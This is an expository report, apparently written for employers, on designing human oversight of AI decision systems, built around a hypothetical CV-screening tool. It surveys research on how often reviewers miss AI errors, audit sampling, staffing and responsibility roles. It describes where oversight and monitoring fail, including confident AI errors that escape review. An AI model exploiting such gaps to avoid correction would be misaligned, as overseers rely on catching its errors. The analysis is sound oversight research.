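The experiment tests oversight under rather artificial conditions. The professionals saw a table of six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and had to guess who was better at arithmetic. They had no CVs, so they had little chance of spotting a particular wrong recommendation. The result about the warning is harder to dismiss, because the professionals could see the generic AI's preferences for men and Germans and needed no further information to discount them.

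The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes continuously. These remedies seem sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

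### Whether adding a person improves the result

A person can catch some of an AI's errors and still make the overall result worse by overturning too many of its correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

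*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this loss disappears if one counts only the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that it was fading. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same research team, finds a larger loss of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons. It also confirms the gain over people alone, at 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. Results of individual experiments vary widely around these averages.

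How well people and an AI perform together depends largely on which is better at the task alone. In the 2024 analysis, the two together outperformed either alone where people were better than the AI, but did much worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used similar methods for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

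One exception is the knee study, in which the AI alone was right in about 91% of readings, the clinicians alone in 87%, and the two together in 96%. A reviewer who is slightly less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences across varied questions, including science problems, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then tried several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on how confident the people and the AI were. The best rule was right 69.3% of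 the time, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably show which ones. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve average performance even among experts, in this case professional radiologists. Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve it. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

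That advice may improve accuracy, but it would leave nobody checking the cases that go to the AI. The screening example shows why accuracy may be the wrong target. The software is right about 95% of the rejections it recommends. With a recruiter who catches 44% of its errors and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct rejections, the figure falls to about 88%. By the measure used in the meta-analyses, the recruiter has made things worse. But the employer now interviews 20 qualified people it would otherwise have lost, along with about 86 people it didn't need to interview. Some employers and the 20 applicants would accept that.

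### What makes the check better or worse

Combining independent judgements has some of the best evidence of the changes researchers have tried. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers reconstructed the outcomes from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

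The final answer in this arrangement is the majority view of two people and an AI, so a wrong AI recommendation is overturned only if both people would judge the case correctly. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the hit rate is *p*². The false-alarm rate is (1 − *p*)², because both people have to be wrong to overturn a correct recommendation. Two recruiters who each judged 85% of the files correctly would catch 72% of the software's errors, or about 33 of the 45. They would overturn about 2% of its correct rejections, or 19 of the 855.

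Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so their errors are not independent. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer in these datasets, the second person rejected that answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice that contradicted their own judgement rejected it 80% of the time. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong, and the second person usually confirmed its correct answers. An employer that adopted it would probably get more decisions right, but might catch fewer of the software's errors than it hoped.

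In the same comparison, people who formed an opinion before getting the AI's advice mostly stuck to it. This protected them from bad advice, but they adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases. That tradeoff may be acceptable for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

Other evidence on having overseers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases. When they judged first, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9%. With only six readers, a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence that judging first helps. Judging first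 also fails if the overseer can already tell what the AI recommended, for instance because the software has sorted the files into two folders.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch an AI's errors. Across the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, whether the AI explained its suggestion made no significant difference. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the summary of a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA, describes how doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states diagnosed written cases with an AI's help. When the AI was systematically biased, their accuracy was 61.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding marked-up images to explain the AI's suggestions raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

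The six breast radiologists followed wrong advice less often when they had heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced the AI. But they always did the round with heatmaps last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In hiring, the form of the information may matter more than whether it counts as an explanation. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research in which people made better choices when the AI rated candidates on several factors than when it gave one overall score. A recruiter can check a rating for work experience against the CV, but a total of 2 out of 5 gives them nothing specific to check. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of applicants, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output.

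Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A confidence score helps an overseer only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence on the questions about deception was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least sure. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant, so the help mainly led people to accept the AI's correct answers.

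The knee study suggests that an AI's confidence could also be used to decide when to withhold its diagnosis. Clinicians did worse with the AI than without it on some scans where its output was in the middle of the range. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding its diagnosis in the doubtful range would have reduced the number of times it misled clinicians by 41.7%. They calculated this from the existing readings and did not test it on new ones. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, withholding doubtful predictions helped when people outperformed the AI, but showing all the predictions was preferable when the AI outperformed people.

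There is little sign that warnings are enough. The knee clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes, the teaching experts had instructions to verify, and the HR and banking professionals knew which system could discriminate, but all three groups still let many errors or much of the bias through. None of these experiments had an unwarned comparison group, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. According to BrainFacts, reminding people that they were responsible for the final hiring decision did not help. This evidence counts against a provider relying on an on-screen notice to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias.

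People are probably worse at catching an AI system's errors when the errors are rare and the watch is long. Older research has established well that radar operators and baggage screeners miss more when targets are rare and when they have been looking for a long time. Experiments on AI advice tend to avoid these conditions, because researchers need enough errors to measure. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms and in about 9% of the knee readings, but the screening software is wrong in only 5% of its recommended rejections. A recruiter on the seven-hundredth file of the week may therefore catch less than the 44% of errors that the teaching experts caught.

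There is good evidence that people miss many of an AI system's errors, that experience does not fully protect them, and that explanations and confidence scores do not reliably solve the problem. There is less evidence on how to help people catch more errors. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend ways to reduce bias without assessing how well these work.

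### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, drew a political conclusion from findings of this kind. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which Crick summarises, he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies assume that people can perform certain tasks, such as recognising a bad recommendation and correcting it.
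2. The evidence shows that people cannot perform these tasks reliably.
3. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they make flawed or controversial systems look safe and so help to legitimise them.
4. Institutions should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

The first premise fits the AI Act fairly well, since Articles 14 and 26 rely on competent overseers without requiring anyone to measure how many errors they catch. It is weaker for rules that want a person involved for other reasons, such as those Crootof and colleagues list.

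The second premise is true only if it includes the word "reliably". The knee clinicians caught two-thirds of the AI's errors with hardly any false alarms, so some people can oversee an AI. But the next group of reviewers may catch a fifth, and an employer cannot tell from its recruiters' qualifications or their own account which group they resemble.

None of these experiments tests the third premise, which is about how institutions behave. It is plausible in Europe because data protection law rewards the appearance of review. Still, oversight can both legitimise a flawed system and protect some people from it. A recruiter who catches 20 of the 45 errors has helped 20 applicants, even if the employer uses the recruiter's name to defend the other 25 rejections.

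Johann Laux replied in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepting that individual overseers are fallible but arguing that institutions can be designed to allow for this, much as democracies do not rely on every official being wise and honest. As Crick puts it, Laux shifts attention from the reviewer to the competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity around them. The interviews with HR and banking professionals support this view, since people who put their employer's interests first and never learn how their decisions turned out are unlikely to improve by trying harder.

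Laux's reply weakens the step from Green's second premise to his third, because a policy could require a well-designed institution instead of merely a person. But the institution would still have to test whether its design works, as Green asks. The arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested was carefully designed and more accurate overall, yet it was worse at stopping the AI's errors, which few people would have guessed without data.

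Human involvement may also have value where it does not improve accuracy. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that oversight could make decisions fairer by reducing bias and error, giving people someone to hold accountable, and bringing empathy into the decision. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student and discovers a learning disability or problems at home. An AI that only compares marks with a fixed standard would penalise the student for them. They recognise that overseers may rely too much on the AI or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, and they think the AI Act only partly supports these three aims.

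This is a good answer to anyone who wants to remove people from decisions because a meta-analysis shows a loss of accuracy, but a weaker answer to Green. Discretion can let in prejudice as well as empathy, as the professionals' own preferences for women and Germans show. Empathy and accountability also depend on someone actually considering the case. A recruiter who reads the file, rather than spending four seconds on each letter, may learn that an applicant left a job to care for a parent, and may invite them even though the software was right about the gap in their employment. An employer that values human involvement for its own sake must therefore still show that the recruiter reads the files.

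## Choosing when a person acts and how many people it takes

Before the software goes live, the employer decides when in the process a person steps in and how many hours of reading to pay for. These two decisions largely determine whether recruiters read the files. To make the first, the employer should list the harms the system can do and work out how fast each one arrives and whether anyone can undo it, before choosing a form of oversight. An employer that chooses the form first, perhaps because "human in the loop" sounds safest, can easily end up with a recruiter who clicks "approve" 900 times without reading the files.

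The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, follows much the same order. The contents page of the edition from DIN, Germany's standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists risk scenarios, then the reaction timeframe, then the selection of measures. It has separate headings for overload and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

### How fast the harm arrives

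For the screening software, the list might look like this:

| Harm | When it arrives | Whether the employer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects a qualified applicant | When the letter goes out | Usually, until someone else has the job |
| A faulty update makes it reject everyone for one job | Within hours | Usually, with many apologies |
| It puts one group of applicants at a disadvantage | Over weeks or months | Rarely, because other people now have the jobs |
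| It recommends an unqualified applicant for interview | At the interview | Yes, at the cost of the interview |

An overseer can prevent a harm only if there is time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between the first sign of trouble and the failure limits what an overseer can do. If the mailing software sends letters every hour and the recruiter looks at the dashboard twice a day, most wrong letters will have gone out before anyone looks. The employer could pay someone to watch all day, but it would be cheaper to hold every letter for two working days, and most applicants would hardly notice the delay.

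Taking over from a machine also takes time. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, treats the handover as a process that uses time and resources and involves uncertainty on both sides. A recruiter who halts the screening at noon may not know which letters have already gone out. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends measuring overseers' average reaction time, but the slowest reactions matter more. If a harm takes ten minutes to occur and one response in ten takes twenty, that response will come too late even if the average is four minutes.

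Some systems leave no time for a person to step in, such as software that blocks a card payment in a fraction of a second, so people can act only beforehand or afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises Baum and Laux's distinction between three kinds of oversight: synchronous, which happens in real time; asynchronous, which happens through periodic review; and anticipatory, in which people decide before the system runs what it may do. The employer could also use anticipatory oversight by setting a rule that the software stops if it rejects more than nine in ten applicants for any one job.

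### Four forms of oversight

Having a person approve each decision before it takes effect suits decisions that do serious harm at once and are hard to undo, if they are few and can wait. The employer pays for reading time on every case, including the 95% that the software got right, and every applicant waits longer for an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes prior approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, says in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and governance the system needs.

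Continuous monitoring works better for operations like the robot warehouse, where trouble develops over seconds or minutes and shows on a screen. Someone has to watch for every hour the system runs, including the long uneventful stretches when attention fades. For screening, a dashboard could show a sudden jump in rejections, but a single wrong rejection would look the same as a correct one.

One person can cover many systems when they intervene only on an alert. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 driverless vehicles, or one for every 43. At more than 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of staff time per ride.

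A system may be wrong without raising an alert. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) examines language models that must either act on a prediction or pass it to a person. Overconfident models acted on predictions they should have passed to a person, while underconfident ones passed along decisions they could have handled. Telling the models the cost of errors and human labour made no difference by itself. Training them on worked examples of reasoning helped most.

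Alerts can also arrive together. A faulty update might flag 300 files on a day when the employer has enough staff to review 30. The employer therefore needs to decide in advance what happens to flagged files that nobody has time to review, and holding them is safer than letting the letters go out.

Reviewing decisions afterwards suits harms that the employer can undo or that appear only in the aggregate. Reviewers might find from three months of logs that the software rejects women with career breaks more often than similar men. Such review delays nobody and takes little work per decision. But it comes too late for an applicant whose job has gone to someone else, and it achieves nothing if nobody is responsible for fixing the problems reviewers find.

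Most employers will need a mixture of these forms of oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them according to the stakes. For the screening software, recruiters could read selected files during the two-day hold, respond to an alert when the rejection rate for a job jumps, and compare groups of applicants every month. They need no extra check for unqualified applicants who get an interview, because interviewers will identify most of them.

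### The draft standards

The contents page of prEN 18229-3 lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It does not list approval before an output takes effect. This omission is consistent with Baum and Laux's view that a person who approves outputs is running the process rather than overseeing it, though the drafters may have had other reasons. A separate heading under remote biometric identification covers the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, which sounds much like requiring approval before effect.

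DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The software company will therefore have more use for the draft than the employer, although some headings concern measures that the deployer carries out.

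The final text of prEN 18229-3 may come quickly. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies can skip the formal vote on certain AI standards after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If they do this here, objections from the 2026 enquiry may not change the first edition.

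ISO/IEC 42105, the international document on the same subject, offers guidance rather than requirements. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) records that the project began in August 2023 and lists the document as a draft international standard, with a German comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. Employers should check whether a final version has appeared since.

### The staffing sum

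If a recruiter needs six minutes to read a file properly and decide whether the software was right, reviewing 900 recommended rejections a week takes 90 hours. Recruiters also have other duties, such as meetings and interviews, so each might realistically spend 25 hours a week reviewing. The employer would then need 3.6 reviewers, or four after rounding up.

A single reviewer with 25 hours for 900 files has 100 seconds per file. That is far better than four seconds, but barely enough to read a CV, let alone compare it with the job requirements.

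Four reviewers have 100 hours a week between them, ten more than a normal week requires. When one is on holiday, the other three have 75 hours. They must either leave 150 files unread or cut their time to five minutes a file. A busy week has the same effect, so an employer that staffs for the average will regularly fall behind.

Having a second person read every file would double the work to 180 hours but might not double the protection. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would be clearly responsible.

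### Reading everything, a sample or only the doubtful files

An employer that will not pay for 90 hours can have recruiters read a random sample of files, or only those where the software's confidence is low. The second option may be more efficient, but how well it works depends on how often the software makes errors with high confidence.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a different task, in which six models looked for errors such as false or unsupported statements in text. gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of all its decisions and in 69% of its wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions made with that much confidence was 47% for gpt-6-luna and between 10% and 30% for the other four. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often chatbots gave a wrong legal conclusion while rating their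 own confidence at nine or more out of ten. This happened in 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI.

Suppose the screening software had the same pattern of confidence as gpt-6-sol. It would be unsure about 108 of its 900 recommended rejections and confident about 792. About 14 of the 45 wrong rejections would be in the doubtful pile and 31 in the confident one. If recruiters caught 44% of the errors they saw, as the experts in the teaching-video experiment did, the results would be roughly these:

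| What recruiters read | Files a week | Hours a week | Wrong rejections they see | Wrong rejections they catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 900 | 90 | 45 | 20 |
| A random sample | 108 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the doubtful files | 108 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
| The doubtful files and a tenth of the rest | 187 | 19 | 17 | 7 or 8 |

If recruiters read everything, the only errors that get through are the 25 they fail to recognise. A random sample lets nearly all the errors through, but gives every wrongly rejected applicant the same chance of a second look. Reading only the doubtful files catches more than twice as many errors as the sample for the same effort. However, the 31 applicants in the confident pile get no second look, and they may have something in common, such as an unusual career path that the software consistently misjudges. The employer would not find out, because nobody reads those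 files. Their rejections are also solely automated decisions under EU data protection law.

Better sorting of which cases go to a person may help, but suppliers can make it look better than it is. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works for a legal AI company, tested software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and passes doubtful cases to a person. In 1,000 cases, an untuned version passed on 72.1% of the cases it would have got wrong, and a tuned version passed on 96.3%.

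The published rates imply that the tuned version passed about 84% of all cases to a person. The untuned version passed on about 73%, so it did no better at finding errors than choosing cases at random. An employer should ask a supplier what share of errors and what share of all cases reach a person.

The last row of the table combines doubtful files with a random sample, which is close to a method with a mathematical guarantee. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have a person review every case below a confidence threshold and spot-check the others with a fixed probability, say one in ten. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so people review more cases, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The spot-checked error moves the threshold further because, at a one-in-ten rate, it represents ten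 errors on average, nine of them unseen.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors nobody reviews will settle near a target chosen in advance, however poor the confidence scores are. The gap between the two is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / *n*

where γ is the spot-check probability, η sets the size of the threshold's steps, and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. With γ at 0.1 and η at 0.05, the top of the fraction is 30. After a week of screening and 45 errors, the gap could be as large as 67 percentage points, so the guarantee is worth little. After a year and 2,340 errors, it is at most 1.3 points.

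The proof also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the employer aims to leave 20% of the 45 errors unreviewed, recruiters will see 36 but, at a 44% hit rate, catch only about 16. If they also wrongly overturned 10% of correct rejections, as the teaching experts did, they would report about eight false errors and only one or two real ones in the week's spot checks. The method would count all of these as errors, so people would read more files than necessary.

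A random sample also has to be large enough to catch errors. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a review in which experts checked data that a language model had processed from clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 of the others they picked at random. Finding no errors in a sample of 24 is only weak evidence that the rest are correct. If recruiters checked 24 random files a week from the high-confidence pile, with its 31 errors in 792, the sample would contain no errors in nearly four weeks out of ten.

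The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs and wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. The employer's sample should therefore include some of the 300 applicants the software did not recommend rejecting. Otherwise the employer cannot tell whether the software applies the same standard to everyone.

The right threshold for "doubtful" depends on what errors and reviews cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that the result is still wrong after review. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, and reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore worthwhile only if

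*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose six minutes of a recruiter's time costs €4, a wrong decision costs the employer €200, and 3% of decisions are still wrong after review. The threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 4/200, or 95%. Since 95% of the rejections the software recommends are correct, reviewing an average file would only break even. If a wrong decision costs €2,000, the threshold rises to almost 97% and reviewing an average file is worthwhile.

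The threshold for review therefore depends largely on whose loss the employer counts. An employer with plenty of good candidates may lose little when it rejects one of them, while the applicant may lose a job, so an employer that counts only its own losses will tend to review too little. The rule also assigns the same loss to every kind of mistake, although an unnecessary interview usually does far less harm than a lost opportunity.

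### Workload limits, breaks and rotation

The staffing calculation assumes that recruiters are as attentive on the last file of the week as on the first. To keep overseers attentive, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, compulsory cool-down periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and rotation between tasks to prevent habituation. Its checklist gives no figures for the workload or the length of the cool-down periods and cites no experiments on whether the measures work.

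The evidence that attention fades is much stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule. A workload limit is still easy to justify because it makes staff shortages visible. A recruiter who spends six minutes on each file and reviews for five hours a day can read 50 files. If 80 arrive, a limit of 50 leaves 30 unread files for the employer to see. Without a limit, the recruiter will probably read all 80 more quickly, and the employer will see no problem in the records. The limit has to be a maximum, however. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and a manager who expects 50 files a day regardless of difficulty has created such a target.

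A recruiter who rotates between job types, reviewing warehouse jobs on Monday and nursing jobs on Tuesday, may stay more alert but will know less about each. Breaks are easier to recommend because their only drawback is the time they take. An employer can test its schedule by comparing how many known errors recruiters catch early and late in a shift.

### When the answer is not to deploy

The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a defective design, and that organisations should not deploy it until they have dealt with the risks. It does not define "frequent", and the number of interventions alone would be a poor test, because a car that often needs advice while safely parked is less worrying than one that needs a rescue once a month at high speed.

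Outsiders often cannot tell how much a system depends on human help. Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles does not show how often the vehicles need help or what would happen without it. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an inquiry into American driverless-car companies and criticised "a stunning lack of transparency" about their use of remote assistants.

An employer is in a better position, because it can test the software on old applications, or have recruiters read new ones independently before the software sends any letters. It should first decide how many wrong rejections it can accept. Suppose the limit is ten a week. Recruiters who read every file and catch 44% of the errors miss 56%, so the software can make at most about 18 errors a week. It makes 45, so about 25 remain after review. Hiring more recruiters to do the same check will not help, because the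 four already read every file.

The employer could look for better software or a way to make its reviewers much more accurate. If neither works, it should have people read all 1,200 applications without the software. At six minutes each, that would take 120 hours a week, only 30 more than checking the software's rejections.

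## Naming the people responsible

Suppose the employer keeps the software and has four recruiters read the rejections. One Monday, a faulty update makes the software reject nearly everyone who applies for a driving job. Each recruiter overturns a few dozen of these rejections and assumes that one of the others has reported the problem. The IT department assumes that the software company tested the update. The HR director approved the purchase a year ago and has heard nothing since. Nobody halts the software until Thursday, because the employer never made anyone responsible for halting it.

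### Five roles

The employer can prevent this by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. The law already separates the provider's responsibilities from the deployer's, but the deployer's need to be divided further.

| Role | In the example | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software company | Controls, information and instructions that make oversight possible |
| Accountable executive | The HR director | The decision to use the software, the money for reviewers and the number of wrong rejections the employer will accept |
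| Owner | The recruitment systems manager | Settings, updates, input data and the link to the mailing software |
| Overseer | A reviewing recruiter | Judging the outputs, intervening and reporting problems |
| Front-line user | The coordinator who sends letters and books interviews | Carrying out the final decision correctly and reporting anything odd |

In the driving-job case, the owner should have tested the update before it went live, and the overseer for driving jobs should have reported the problem on Monday. If the overseer had no time to report it because the employer hired too few reviewers, the executive should answer for the understaffing. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Different people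 can hold that power and that responsibility. For example, a recruiter can have the power to halt the screening system, while the HR director answers for buying it.

A small employer won't have enough people to fill every role separately. The executive can also be the owner, since neither role involves checking the other's outputs. The overseer can also be a front-line user, such as a recruiter who overturns a rejection and then books the interview. In that case, somebody else should watch the overall pattern of decisions.

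Making one person both owner and overseer is riskier. Managers usually judge an owner on how fast the company fills vacancies and what each hire costs. Reopening a rejection takes time and may lead to another interview, and halting the software for a day worsens those figures. Even an honest owner will be tempted to decide that a problem is small. If the employer has nobody else to act as overseer, someone outside recruitment should regularly recheck a sample of the decisions.

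Uber's self-driving division had a similar arrangement in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety, including raising safety objections. A few months before the crash, the division cut the number of staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

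### The designation record

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and other bodies. A department, a shared mailbox or a second AI system therefore cannot be the overseer. The text of the article on the European Commission's website does not mention a written designation, so the record described here is good practice that goes beyond the wording of the Act.

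A record helps both sides. The employer can show who was overseeing the software on a given day, and the recruiter can show what powers and time the employer had granted. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list what anyone should ask about a human's part in a decision system: who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A useful record answers most of these questions. An invented one for the employer might look like this:

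| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Application screening software, version 4.2 |
| Scope | All recommended rejections for driving and warehouse jobs |
| Overseer | Maria Keller, senior recruiter |
| Shifts | Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 14:00; at most 50 files a day |
| Deputy | Tom Adeyemi, recruiter; if both are away, letters stay on hold |
| Powers | Disregard, override or reverse any rejection in scope; halt screening for these jobs without prior approval |
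| Reports to | Head of compliance on oversight; head of recruitment on other work |
| Accountable executive | HR director |
| In force from | 4 January 2027 |
| Next review | 5 July 2027, or before any new version goes live |

The record gives both a name and a post because a name alone is out of date when Keller resigns, and "senior recruiter" alone doesn't identify who is responsible if the employer has three of them or the post is vacant. The version number matters because Keller may understand version 4.2 but not know what changed in version 5. The employer should also keep old records, since an applicant may complain months after the rejection.

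Keller oversees only certain jobs so that each file has one overseer, which avoids the unclear responsibility that Gaube and colleagues warned of. The second reporting line lets Keller report a problem to someone who doesn't lose by hearing about it.

An employer can also write a record like this dishonestly. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that makes a system look as good as possible. If Keller has never seen the record, or spends her mornings interviewing, the record only names someone for the employer to blame. She should read and agree to it before it takes effect, and be able to refuse if she doesn't actually have the hours or powers it lists.

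### Named people in finance, medicine and aviation

British financial regulation has a much stricter version of this idea. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

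Under this regime, a regulator must approve a person before they take up a senior management function. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and a bank must also keep a map showing how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it must show that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. For less senior staff who could do significant harm, the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for the job. The government proposed a lighter version in 2025, so firms should check the current details.

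The evidence that the regime changes conduct is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But the firms were answering the regulator that enforces the regime, and there was no comparable group of exempt firms. Enforcement cases do at least show that individuals can be penalised. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier in an IT migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. An executive who buys screening software and relies on the supplier's assurances is in a similar position.

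Health care in England offers a closer model for the employer. NHS safety standards require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. Each officer approves their own organisation's safety case, so the deployer cannot rely wholly on the manufacturer's officer, who doesn't know its wards or staff.

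An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that the rule has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over much of the flying. On her account, engineers, software and crew now share control, but responsibility has not been divided in the same way.

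### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her metaphor, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. But two of the three had spent most of their careers in planes they monitored more than they flew, and Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun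 to replace the sensors on that model.

Elish traces part of the blame to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A notice that "a recruiter must verify every recommendation" protects screening software in a similar way, because any error the software makes can be blamed on the recruiter for not catching it.

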